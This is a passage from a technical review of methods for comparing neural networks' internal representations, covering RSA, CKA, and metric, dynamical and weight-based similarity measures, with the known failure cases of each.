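Noise in a readout weight changes the output in proportion to the hidden unit's activity, so a unit that should have no effect on the output begins to affect it. Suppose each readout weight has independent noise with variance s². The expected squared error is s² for the network that holds only a, but 101s² for the network that holds (a, 10b), because the noise lets the colour unit's large activity affect the output. Similarly, large readout weights amplify errors in W₁.

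Adding suitably scaled noise to the weights of both layers increases the loss by an amount proportional to ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² plus a constant, where H is the table of hidden states and W₂ is the second layer's weight matrix. Minimum representation-norm solutions are the ones that minimise this quantity, so only they are optimally robust to this noise.

Good performance on new data doesn't favour task-specific representations, since it also depends only on W₂W₁. Braun and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks may develop similar representations because both face pressure to tolerate errors in their connections. In a brain, such errors could come from fluctuations in synaptic strength.

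### What linear predictivity and RSA pick up

Braun and colleagues randomly varied the weights of small linear networks while keeping each network within one type of solution. They then predicted one network's hidden states from another's. On average, R² was slightly higher between networks with the same function, but the type of solution affected it much more.

Between networks with different functions, R² was highest when the predictions came from a least-squares network and lowest when they came from a minimum weight-norm network. A task-agnostic network keeps information that its own task doesn't need, which helps predict other networks. For example, the hidden state (a, 10b), where a is shape and b is colour, perfectly predicts both the shape-only and colour-only networks. The shape-only network explains just 1% of the variance in (a, 10b), even when both networks output the shape.

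RSA scores between task-specific networks stayed constant during the random walk, but scores involving a least-squares network varied unpredictably, even when both networks had the same function. RSA was therefore a reliable guide to function only when the networks were already restricted to one task-specific type.

A linear decoder fitted to the hidden states at the start of a walk also soon stopped working, even though the network's output never changed. Neuroscientists have recorded similar drift in animals whose behaviour remained stable. A change in hidden states is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of a change in function.

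No one can yet list every solution for a general nonlinear network, so Braun and colleagues modified trained ones. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image set. They then used optimisation to reshape its hidden states for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image.

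They also tried four changes that exactly preserve the network's output on the training images. Three were rescaling units, duplicating them and adding units that the next layer ignores. The fourth changed the input weights in directions that never occur in the training images. Noise in the images harmed only networks with the fourth change. Noise in the weights harmed networks with the other three, though it harmed those with duplicated units less because the copies' errors partly averaged out. The pattern matches the linear theory, but these experiments show only that such networks exist and give little evidence of how often training produces them.

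### Clustering the units of a digit classifier

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tried to change a network's internal organisation through training. They trained small image networks on MNIST and compared the 800 hidden units just before the output layer. Twenty networks had ordinary training. Another 20 had an additional loss, which worked as follows:

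1. Label each unit with the digit to which it responds most strongly.
2. Pull together the response patterns of units with the same label.
3. Push apart the response patterns of units with different labels.

RSA and CKA treat each image as a point whose coordinates are the units' responses. Bertram and colleagues also treated each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the images. They call this cloud of units the encoding manifold. It was continuous in ordinary networks, but the additional loss split it into clusters, each specialising in one digit.

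They compared these clouds using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. Like soft matching, it looks for the best plan P for pairing units in one network with units in the other, but it minimises a different cost:

Σ (Cᵢₖ − Dⱼₗ)² Pᵢⱼ Pₖₗ

Here Cᵢₖ is the distance between units i and k in one network, and Dⱼₗ is the distance between units j and l in the other. The formula gives a low value if the plan pairs units that are close together in one network with units that are close together in the other. Bertram and colleagues rescaled the distance between the networks and subtracted it from 1 to get a similarity.

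The table gives the main results. The first four rows measure similarity to ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of encoding manifolds | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Attribution entropy | 5.919 | 5.756 |
| Attribution overlap between digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
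| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

None of the three standard scores differed significantly between the groups, but the similarity of the encoding manifolds fell by almost half. This drop mainly shows that the additional loss worked, because Bertram and colleagues designed the loss to change what their measure detects. They need evidence that doesn't depend on the measure to show that the networks compute differently.

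Part of that evidence comes from attributions, which estimate how much each unit contributes to the output for a digit. Each attribution is the unit's activity multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. Entropy measures how widely the contributions are spread, and overlap measures how similar they are for different digits. Both were lower in clustered networks than in ordinary ones, and the differences were statistically clear but modest. If the entropies use natural logarithms, they correspond to contributions spread evenly over about 372 units in ordinary networks and 316 in clustered ones. The overlap was 12% lower in clustered networks.

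Some of this change follows directly from the loss. A unit that responds to only one digit contributes little activity for the other digits, so its attributions become more specialised even if the readout works much as before. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that the loss changed both how sharply units were tuned and how they were connected, and that they haven't separated these effects.

A larger difference appeared in the preceding layer. Bertram and colleagues linked channels (groups of units that apply the same filter) that had similar weights, then measured how much linked channels tended to prefer the same digit. This measure, called assortativity, was 0.277 in ordinary networks and 0.501 in clustered ones. In the 800-unit layer, it was only 0.077 and 0.086, respectively.

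The blur test is the weakest part of the evidence. The difference of 3.6 percentage points was significant when averaged over the three heaviest levels of blur, but not at any single level. With light blur, the clustered networks did slightly better, at 87.3% against 87.0%.

The experiment still shows that RSA and CKA can miss a large change in how units divide up the work, partly because both scores ignore rotations. Soft matching is sensitive to rotations, but Bertram and colleagues didn't include it among the eight standard measures they tested. RSA and CKA did fall somewhat in a separate series with increasingly strong clustering, reaching 0.897 and 0.936 at the strongest setting.

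Bertram and colleagues found a related result in recordings of 1,139 neurons from a mouse retina. They chose two samples of about 100 neurons each, one spread across the encoding manifold and the other concentrated in ten tight groups. The concentrated sample covered much less of the variety in the neurons' responses, but its RSA score against the full population was higher, at 0.95 compared with 0.89 for the spread sample. Both samples came from that population, so high scores are less surprising here than they would be between two separate systems.

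### Confounds in the stimuli

Two networks can also score high because of the inputs chosen for the comparison. If every drawing is either a red circle or a blue square, a network that encodes only shape and a network that encodes only colour have identical hidden states. Adding equal numbers of blue circles and red squares lowers their CKA from 1 to 0.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed that two systems can get a high RSA score without their features matching one to one. RSA compares distances, so the score can be high if objects that are far apart on one feature are also far apart on the other. For example, one system might respond to how shiny objects are and another to their overall shape. They would get a high RSA score on a set where similarly shiny objects also have similar shapes.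 The paper calls this a mimic effect. It uses the term modulation effect for the change in score when the same two systems receive different stimuli.

They tested both effects with VGG-16, an image network, and photographs in ten categories:

1. They trained one network on the ordinary photographs and measured the distances between categories in its hidden states.
2. They added a single coloured pixel to each photograph, at a position that revealed its category. The positions for two categories were far apart if the ordinary network's hidden states for them were far apart.
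3. They trained a second network on the altered photographs.

The second network relied entirely on the pixel, classifying the altered photographs perfectly but doing no better than chance without it. The ordinary network ignored the pixel, yet on the altered photographs the two networks' RSA score was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions didn't follow the ordinary network's distances, or when the test photographs had no pixel.

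Dujmović and colleagues applied the same method to brain recordings. They arranged small patches on images according to the distances between responses in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. A network that used only the patches matched the monkey's responses as well as a network trained on ordinary images did.

Dujmović and colleagues argue that such confounds can also arise in photographs nobody has arranged, because categories usually form a hierarchy. Cats and dogs are more like each other than like ships in shape, colour and texture, so networks that use different features could still produce similar distances. They placed pixels according to such a hierarchy, with those for animate and inanimate things in different parts of the image, and report that misleadingly high scores are plausible under these conditions too. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment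 using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* uses this argument to explain how networks with high RSA scores can fail to account for most psychological experiments on vision.

Testing with new stimuli can expose a mimic effect, as removing the pixel did. But an experimenter who doesn't know the confound may not know which stimuli to change. Dujmović and colleagues argue that statistical corrections may fail for the same reason.

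### Easy features dominate the hidden states

A score can be misleading even without artificial confounds. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two independent features of a list of 32 binary numbers. The easy feature was the value of one number, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly and reported them in the same way, through separate outputs.

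Nevertheless, in the hidden layer just before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Lampinen and colleagues shifted the hidden states along each feature's direction and confirmed that the networks used both features. A shift along either feature's direction could reverse every answer about that feature without affecting answers about the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller shift.

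Network 3 encodes shape and colour equally reliably, but shape accounts for most of its variance. Its CKA is therefore 0.99 with a network that encodes only shape and 0.11 with a network that encodes only colour.

Lampinen and colleagues describe the same pattern with RSA. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

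The easy feature has an advantage partly because networks learn it first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Hard features also allow more intermediate steps. For example, a network can check whether exactly one of two inputs is on in two ways:

- Check that at least one is on, and that they aren't both on.
- Check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first.

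These methods produce different hidden states. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all the patterns of inputs relevant to the hard feature, and also trained that feature first, the gap disappeared. So some of the low scores between networks trained on hard tasks may reflect real differences in computation. The high scores between networks trained on both features and networks trained only on the easy one are more clearly misleading, because only the first group performs the function for the hard feature.

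The bias appeared in several kinds of network, including transformers, but it wasn't universal. In one experiment, image networks with skip connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. With one common optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching units off during training), the hard feature eventually had a slight advantage.

Changing the measure may not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a measure that ignored variance would give weight to many directions that contain only noise. Interventions help show whether a feature matters, but researchers usually use the same variance-based methods to choose where to intervene, so they may never test weakly represented features.

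### Low scores with the same function

Two networks can also score differently but behave alike. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari et al., 2023) used an optimisation procedure to alter a network's hidden states, changing CKA considerably without substantially changing the network's behaviour. A related paper, *Deceiving the CKA Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, traced part of the problem to outliers and to changes that keep the classes linearly separable.

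A single outlier can make CKA low even when two networks give the same outputs. Suppose Network 1 outputs the shape and we test it on 1,000 drawings, 250 of each type. If we move the hidden state for one red circle by 1,000 units along the colour axis, the CKA between the original and altered sets of hidden states falls from 1 to about 0.004. Every output stays the same because the decoder ignores the colour unit. Researchers can check for this effect by removing outliers and recalculating CKA.

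### Are these cases rare?

People who use similarity scores can reply that many of these failures involve claims the scores were never meant to support. Bertram and colleagues concede that RSA and CKA were not intended to show that two networks have the same circuits. The scores have a good record for other purposes. For example, CKA has successfully matched layers in separately trained image networks, and *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) cites this as a reason for using CKA to compare networks of different sizes.

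Scores can also help predict behaviour. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared language models by CKA and had them play games together. Pairs with higher CKA cooperated more, even after the analysis controlled for how similarly the models behaved. CKA was a stronger predictor than the four other factors in the analysis. In one game, however, differences in behaviour had a significant effect and CKA did not. These results suggest that CKA captures something relevant to behaviour, but they don't show that models with high scores use the same mechanism.

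A stronger defence is that ordinary training may rarely produce the most troubling cases. Bertram and colleagues needed a special loss, Dujmović and colleagues chose the positions of the pixels, and Davari et al. optimised the hidden states to change CKA. Braun and colleagues' digit classifiers developed task-specific representations under ordinary training from small starting weights, and the elephants appeared only after deliberate changes. Their proofs show which solutions exist, not which ones training will find. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent often favours solutions with small weights or other desirable properties, which could restrict the hidden states enough for comparisons to be informative.

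Lampinen and colleagues discuss homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of what is possible in principle. It allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so ordinary analysis of the intermediate states reveals almost nothing. But it is too slow for many practical uses, and the need for efficiency may likewise push brains and trained networks towards simpler representations. Under Contravariance Theory, discussed earlier, hard tasks also leave fewer solutions to choose from. Lampinen and colleagues also offer a less reassuring explanation for the similarities researchers find, which is that every system represents the easiest features most strongly.

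Ordinary training doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that the size of the starting weights alone could make linear networks trained on the same task look similar or different. Wide networks with large starting weights could look alike even when trained on different tasks, because they learned little specific to either task (lazy learning).

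Lampinen and colleagues also trained their networks without a special loss to make the hidden states misleading, although they did design the tasks. In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, transformers of different sizes learned an artificial language with a hierarchical structure. Transformers with similar hidden states did not always make similar predictions, and the results depended on which hidden states the researchers compared.

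## What do comparisons of sensitivity, dynamics or weights add?

A representation matrix contains the network's hidden state for each input. It doesn't show how that state would change if the input changed slightly, how it develops over time or which weights produced it. Researchers who can differentiate the network, record it over time or read its weights can compare these properties too.

### How a network stretches its inputs

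Suppose shape and colour vary continuously from −1 to +1, so that a square can gradually become a circle and blue can shade into red. The Jacobian J of a hidden layer is a table with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input property. Each entry is the rate at which that unit changes with that property. A small change v in the input moves the hidden state by Jv, and the squared distance it moves is

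‖Jv‖² = vᵀGv, where G = JᵀJ

The matrix G, called the pullback metric, therefore records how much the network stretches small changes in every direction.

Network 1's hidden state is (a, b), so J and G are both the identity matrix. Network 2 rotates that state, which doesn't change distances, so its G is the same. Network 3's hidden state is (3a, b), so its G is diag(9, 1), the matrix with 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Network 4's hidden state is (a, ab), so its G varies from drawing to drawing. When a drawing is halfway between a square and a circle, a is 0, so changing the colour doesn't move the hidden state.

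Training changes where a network stretches its inputs. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) trained a network with three hidden units to tell one half of a circle from the other. Unlike the untrained network, the trained one stretched the circle around the two class boundaries, so a small change of angle there moved the hidden state a long way.

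The pullback metric can also separate the stages of a computation. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025), networks reduced each of two input angles to a yes-or-no value, then combined the values with a logical operation such as AND. The hidden layer stretched space near each angle's boundary between "yes" and "no", while the output layer stretched it only where the final answer changed. For AND, crossing one angle's boundary changes the answer only if the other angle's value is "yes". So the hidden layer had separated the "yes" and "no" ranges of each angle, and the output layer had applied the logical operation.

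### Metric Similarity Analysis

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, turned the pullback metric into a distance between networks, called Metric Similarity Analysis (MSA). At each input, they solve

Gv = λG′v

where G and G′ are the two networks' metrics. Each solution λ, a generalised eigenvalue, is the squared stretch of one network divided by the squared stretch of the other, along the direction v. The distance at that input is

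d(G, G′) = 1 − √(λ_min / λ_max)

For example, G is the identity matrix for Network 1, and G′ is diag(4, 1) for a network with hidden state (2a, b). The eigenvalues are 1/4 and 1, so the distance is 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5. For Networks 1 and 3, the smaller eigenvalue is 1/9 and the distance is 0.67. MSA averages this distance over the inputs.

The MSA distance doesn't depend on rotations of the hidden states, the coordinates used to describe the inputs, or how the hidden states are folded. A flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up have an MSA distance of 0, because rolling doesn't stretch the sheet, whereas the Procrustes distance between them would be large. This can be a disadvantage, because two networks can have an MSA distance of 0 and still differ in what a linear readout can recover. For example, a linear readout can recover a point's position along the flat sheet but not around the roll.

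MSA is also unaffected by any stretch that is equal in all directions, even if its strength varies from input to input. With one input variable there is only one eigenvalue, so the distance is always 0 and MSA couldn't detect the stretching that Pellegrino and Chadwick found on the circle.

### Rich and lazy networks

Large starting weights tend to produce lazy learning, in which the hidden layer stays close to its random starting state, while small ones tend to produce rich learning, in which the layer develops features suited to the task.

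Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained rich and lazy networks to sort points in a square into classes. The two kinds were nearly identical when compared with Procrustes, but MSA showed them to be less similar than networks of the same kind trained from different random seeds. Brandon and colleagues provide independent evidence that the difference matters. When they withheld one region of inputs during training, only the rich networks gave correct answers in that region.

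In a second test, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino varied the learning regime, the number of classes and the random seed. MSA similarity fell steadily as networks differed in more of these settings, while RSA and CCA scores did not. This is weaker evidence for MSA, because a new task and a new seed need not change a network's computation by similar amounts.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also compared recurrent networks with state-space models, whose recurrent dynamics are linear. Both had to remember two angles during a delay and then reproduce them. The researchers treated time as a third input variable so that they could compare how the hidden states changed over time as well as how they depended on the angles. MSA grouped the models by architecture and separated trained from untrained ones. Under RSA, a trained recurrent network was equally similar to trained and untrained state-space models.

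Their last example was Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text. Its outputs are random, so they replaced G with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the probabilities of different outputs change with the input. They blended four prompts to make a continuous two-dimensional set. Its geometry changed systematically as they varied the guidance setting, which controls how closely images follow the prompt. This shows the method can run on a large model, but they had no independent measure of how much the model's computation had changed.

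MSA has two requirements that RSA and CKA do not. The network's function must be known so that its derivatives can be computed, and the inputs must form a well-characterised set with few dimensions. To use MSA on brain recordings, researchers would first have to fit a model to densely sampled responses.

### Identical hidden states, different updates

Derivatives with respect to the weights show how further training would change a network. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) uses them to compare tasks, mainly at a network's output layer.

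For one training example, let a now stand for the hidden state entering the output layer and e for the error at each output. The gradient g contains every product of an entry of a and an entry of e. Averaging ggᵀ over a task's examples gives its Fisher matrix F. The Fisher alignment of two tasks is the cosine between their Fisher matrices, and its numerator is

⟨F₁, F₂⟩ = average of (a·a′)²(e·e′)²

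where one example comes from each task.

We can apply this to two copies of Network 1, one trained to name the shape and the other the colour. Suppose they have the same four outputs: circle, square, red and blue. The shape task produces errors only at the first two outputs, and the colour task only at the last two, so e·e′ is always 0. The Fisher alignment is therefore 0, although the hidden states are identical and RSA and CKA both equal 1. Sweeney proves that no score computed from hidden states alone can detect this difference.

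The example is extreme because the tasks use separate outputs, and it doesn't cover updates to earlier layers. But a similar problem arises in language models, where tasks share one vocabulary. Sweeney tried to predict which training data would best prepare a model for a new task. The prompt stayed fixed, so the hidden states were identical, but the word that counted as correct varied. A method based on hidden states chose the right data 20% of the time, no better than guessing, while Sweeney's method chose it 66.7% of the time. On more natural differences between 100 domains of text, methods based on hidden states were competitive. The extra information therefore seems most useful when hidden states can't distinguish the tasks.

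Computing the alignment directly with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would take about 61 GiB per task for the table of products between output errors alone. Sweeney's approximation, FisherSketch, compresses each task to a 16 KB summary, but it still needs labelled examples and outputs that mean the same thing in both tasks.

### Comparing weights

Weights determine what a network does, but comparing them number by number would be misleading. Reordering a ReLU network's hidden units, or rescaling them and compensating in the next layer, changes the weights but not the function it computes.

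For some networks, these are the only changes that preserve the function. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) cites Phuong and Lampert (2020), who identified such a class among ReLU networks whose layers never get wider. If two networks in this class compute the same function, they must have the same hidden units, up to order and scale. This is a rare case in which equal outputs imply equal computations, but only if the outputs agree exactly, which agreement on a finite test set doesn't guarantee.

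Armenta gives a small example in which a layer gets wider. Two networks each have one input x, two hidden units and one output. For positive x, one network's units contribute x and 2x to the output, while the other's contribute 1.5x each. Both output 3x, but no reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other.

Armenta's alternative is to compare networks through a knowledge matrix, which doesn't require matching units. Around almost every input, a ReLU network computes a linear function plus a constant, Jx + c, where J is now the Jacobian of the outputs rather than the hidden units. The knowledge matrix is

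M(x) = [J diag(x) | c]

It has a row for each output, a column for each input value and a final column for the constants. Each entry before the final column is one input's contribution to one output, and each row adds up to that output.

One version of Network 3 outputs a and the other outputs b. For a red circle, where a = b = 1, both have the hidden state (3, 1) and the output 1. Their knowledge matrices are (1, 0 | 0) and (0, 1 | 0), which shows that one output came from the shape and the other from the colour.

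### A rescaled copy of the same network

Armenta used three image networks to test how standard scores respond to a change that doesn't affect a network's function. Armenta multiplied each unit by a random factor between 0 and 2, adjusted the other weights to compensate, and compared the last hidden layer before and after, using 25,000 images and 50 random rescalings per network.

| Measure | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
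|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.935 |
| RSA (Spearman) | 0.841 | 0.908 | 0.958 |
| Procrustes distance, share of maximum | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

None of these measures scored the networks as exactly equivalent. CCA and PWCCA, which the experiment didn't include, would give a perfect score. Armenta proves that the knowledge matrix is also unchanged.

CKA still gave the rescaled copies by far the highest similarity, so the result is less damaging to CKA than it may seem. CKA was only 0.36 to 0.54 between two different architectures, and at most 0.06 between a trained network and a randomly initialised one. The drop would also have been smaller if the random factors had been closer to 1.

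The knowledge matrix has the opposite weakness. Two networks that compute the same function around an input have the same matrix there, whatever their hidden layers do. The two small networks that output 3x have the same matrix at every input, even though their units contribute different amounts. Comparing matrices can therefore show that two networks respond to different parts of the input, but not that they compute the same function by different methods.

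Armenta points out that, for ReLU networks, the knowledge matrix contains the same information as a standard attribution method that multiplies each input by its gradient, together with a term for the biases. The matrix's independence from the hidden units doesn't necessarily make it more useful. When Armenta tried to detect images altered to fool AlexNet, the network's last hidden layer worked better than the knowledge matrix with five of six detectors.

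### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

In a recurrent network, much of the computation lies in how one hidden state leads to the next. Two networks can pass through similar states while following different rules, or follow equivalent rules through differently shaped sets of states. Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), introduced by Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) in *Beyond Geometry*, compares the rules. It has three steps:

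1. Join each hidden state to several earlier ones, [x(t), x(t − τ), …, x(t − pτ)]. This is called delay embedding, and the added history can help make up for missing units.
2. Reduce these long lists to r principal components, scaled to equal variance. Fit a matrix A that predicts the next step from the current one: v(t + 1) ≈ Av(t).
3. Find the rotation or reflection C that best aligns the two networks' matrices:

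   DSA = min ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖

The second step relies on Koopman theory, which shows that a nonlinear system can become linear when described by enough functions of its state. In practice, A is approximate because it uses a limited number of functions.

The third step modifies Procrustes distance, which applies C only once. Here C appears twice because A₂ maps each state to the next. C⁻¹ converts a state into the second network's coordinates, A₂ moves it forward one step, and C converts the result back.

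Suppose one network's state moves 10° around a circle at each step and another's moves 20°. The fitted matrices are rotations by these angles, and the DSA distance between them is 0.25. If both states moved 10° but in opposite directions, a reflection would align them and the distance would be 0.

### Tests on recurrent networks

Ostrow and colleagues chose tests where they already knew something about the dynamics. In one, they trained 240 recurrent networks to remember the most recent pulse on each of three channels. Each pulse is +1 or −1, so there are eight possible memories, and earlier work had shown that such networks store them as eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube. Procrustes distances grouped the networks by architecture, but DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier that used them to guess the architecture did little better than chance.

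A second test did the reverse, comparing three kinds of noisy network that made decisions in different ways. One kind amplified small differences until it settled on a choice, one accumulated evidence stably, and one gradually lost evidence. The experimenters chose the inputs so that the average paths of the hidden states looked the same. Procrustes on the averages couldn't separate the three kinds, while DSA separated them almost perfectly. But DSA also used the noise in individual trials, which averaging had removed from the Procrustes data, so some of its advantage came from better data.

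Ostrow and colleagues then simulated a ring attractor, a network whose stable states form a ring, like the network of neurons that tracks which way an animal is facing. Bending the ring changed the Procrustes distance considerably, but the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to π. When they removed neurons to cut the ring into a line, the DSA distance jumped sharply.

DSA can also compare the dynamics of training. Ostrow and colleagues applied it to statistics of networks collected during training and identified with 88.5% accuracy which of four learning rules each network had used. An earlier linear classifier reached about 55%. Across a wide range of settings, DSA's accuracy averaged 81%.

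These settings include the number of delays and the number of components. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) notes that the delay can be difficult to choose in practice, because one that is too short can miss nonlinear dynamics. Researchers also need hidden states recorded at evenly spaced times, but they don't need the weights.

### Faster versions

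DSA is slow for studies of many networks because it has to search for the best C for every pair. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) introduced fastDSA, which uses quicker searches that don't require C to be an exact rotation at every step. It also chooses the number of components automatically, by discarding those too weak to distinguish from noise. In the ring experiments, fastDSA was about 15 times faster than DSA and gave similar results.

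Some faster alternatives compare only the eigenvalues of A, which describe how quickly patterns grow, decay or rotate. Behrad and colleagues built two nonlinear systems with the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, the directions of those patterns. FastDSA separated the two systems, while an eigenvalue-based method separated them poorly.

Whether this sensitivity is desirable depends on what should count as the same dynamics. If two linear systems have the same eigenvalues, all distinct, an invertible linear map can always convert one system into the other. A researcher who considers such maps harmless would want the distance between the systems to be zero. Ostrow and colleagues mention the option of letting C be any invertible matrix, but the result is then no longer a true metric.

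### Does DSA test for the same computation?

DSA aims to detect topological conjugacy. Two systems with update rules f and g are conjugate if some reversible relabelling of states, h, satisfies

h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. Relabelling and then taking a step must give the same result as taking a step and then relabelling.

*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that DSA, used as a test of conjugacy, can produce false matches and miss real ones. For example, it misses the match between a system that halves its state at every step and one that divides its state by 8. These systems are conjugate because cubing converts the first into the second: (x/2)³ = x³/8. But the fitted matrices are the single numbers 0.5 and 0.125, so the DSA distance is 0.375.

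Conversely, a rotation can align two fitted matrices without corresponding to any relabelling of states. Godara and colleagues give an example with Bernoulli shifts, systems that move through a random sequence one symbol at a time. This failure would remain even if the Koopman description were exact and infinite.

They propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which searches only among alignments that come from a relabelling:

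1. Choose a family of possible relabellings h.
2. For each one, fit the matrix P that best converts the measurements of one system into those of the other.
3. Find the relabelling that gives the smallest value of ‖PA₁ − A₂P‖ / ‖P‖.

Godara and colleagues tested CSA and DSA on ten versions of the logistic map, a simple equation whose behaviour ranges from steady to chaotic. CSA was better at recognising systems that differed only by a known relabelling, but the family of relabellings it was given included the correct one. For two trained networks with hundreds of units, nobody knows which family to choose.

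Conjugacy may also be too permissive a criterion. The two decaying systems are conjugate even though one loses its memory much faster, and a neuroscientist studying working memory would probably want to distinguish them. A DSA distance above zero between conjugate systems can therefore reflect an important difference.

### Separating inputs from internal dynamics

DSA assumes that each state depends only on earlier states, which is rarely true of networks that receive changing inputs. Suppose one network has the rule

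x(t + 1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)

and its input u is random from step to step. Another network simply copies its input, x(t + 1) = u(t), but its input changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between steps. Both produce hidden states that keep about 90% of their value from one step to the next. DSA would fit A ≈ 0.9 to both and find no difference, although only one of the networks has a memory.

Huang and Rajan (2026), in *InputDSA*, describe a version that also uses the inputs. It fits

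x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

so A describes the internal dynamics and B describes how the input enters the network. In the example, A is 0.9 for the first network and 0 for the second, while B is 1 for both. InputDSA then builds a controllability matrix for each network,

K = (B, AB, A²B, …)

which traces an input's effect over successive steps. It finds the rotation or reflection that best aligns the two K matrices, then uses it to measure the differences in A and B separately. This alignment is an ordinary Procrustes problem, so it needs no slow search.

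Another difficulty is that an input can reach a recorded unit later through unrecorded units, and a simple fit may wrongly show this as a direct effect. Huang and Rajan reduce this error by also estimating hidden variables. In simulations with two recorded dimensions, their estimates of the input's effect remained useful as the full system grew from 2 to 1,000 dimensions.

They also studied 15 artificial agents trained to find the source of an odour in wind. The five best agents differed from the five worst in how inputs drove their hidden states, but not significantly in their internal dynamics. This suggests the successful agents responded better to wind and odour rather than remembering more. The comparison covers only ten agents and is correlational, so it doesn't show that changing the input mapping would improve a failing agent.

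In recordings from rats deciding which side had produced more clicks, the internal dynamics became stronger and the input's effect weaker around the time the animal apparently committed to a choice. This fits an earlier analysis of the same data, which also found a shift from gathering evidence to holding a decision.

*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies InputDSA to reservoir networks. It compares differences in the networks' structure with differences in their internal dynamics, which is a way to check how well wiring predicts dynamics.

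### Features, information or routing?

The methods need different kinds of access, and they bear on different questions.

| Method | Access needed beyond a table of hidden states | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | Derivatives of the hidden layer and a known set of inputs | Features: how strongly the hidden state responds to different input properties |
| Fisher alignment | Labels, output errors and a shared set of outputs | None of the three directly: how training would change the output layer |
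| Knowledge matrix | Weights or derivatives of the outputs | Routing from input to output, but not the hidden units it passes through |
| DSA | Hidden states at evenly spaced times | Routing from each hidden state to the next, but not to the output |
| InputDSA | The same, plus the input at each time | Routing from input to hidden state and onwards through time |

None of these comparisons measures information content directly. The pullback metric comes closest, because a zero eigenvalue of G means that the hidden state doesn't respond to small changes along some direction of the input. A small positive eigenvalue means only that the response is weak. As with colour in Network 3, a readout can still recover the property perfectly unless noise hides it.

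## How far can a similarity score be trusted?

A similarity score depends on how many inputs and units were used to compute it, as well as on how alike the two networks are. This makes it hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated networks would score.

### Why unrelated data can score above zero

Suppose we take two copies of Network 1 and shuffle the rows of one at random, so that its hidden states no longer belong to the right drawings. Of the 24 possible orders of the four rows, eight keep opposite corners of the square opposite and give a linear CKA of 1. The other 16 give 0.5, so the average is still 0.67.

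The earlier CKA of 0.5 between Networks 1 and 4 looks like moderate similarity, but it is the lowest score that shuffling Network 1 can produce. RSA doesn't have this problem here. Its score is 1 for eight of the orders and −0.5 for the other 16, so its average is 0.

The difference again comes from the diagonal, which only CKA includes. Every input resembles itself in every network, and when there are few inputs, these self-similarities make up much of the table. With two inputs, centring puts the two hidden states on opposite sides of zero, so CKA is 1 for any two networks that each give the inputs different hidden states.

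Having many units makes the problem worse. Random hidden states in a space with many dimensions have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to each other. Their table of dot products is therefore large on the diagonal and close to zero elsewhere, whichever network they came from. For N inputs and two networks of p and q units, all filled with independent random numbers, CKA is approximately

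1 / √((1 + N/p)(1 + N/q))

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) includes this formula from Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024). The formula gives 0.90 for 100 inputs and 900 units in each network, and 0.10 for 900 inputs and 100 units.

Real hidden states are not random numbers, but their average CKA over all shuffles also has an exact formula, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use:

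average shuffled CKA = √(R_X R_Y) / (N − 1)

R is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. It measures the effective number of directions along which the hidden states vary. Network 1's hidden states vary equally along two directions, so R is 2 and the formula gives 2/3, as we found by counting.

### Correcting for missing inputs and missing neurons

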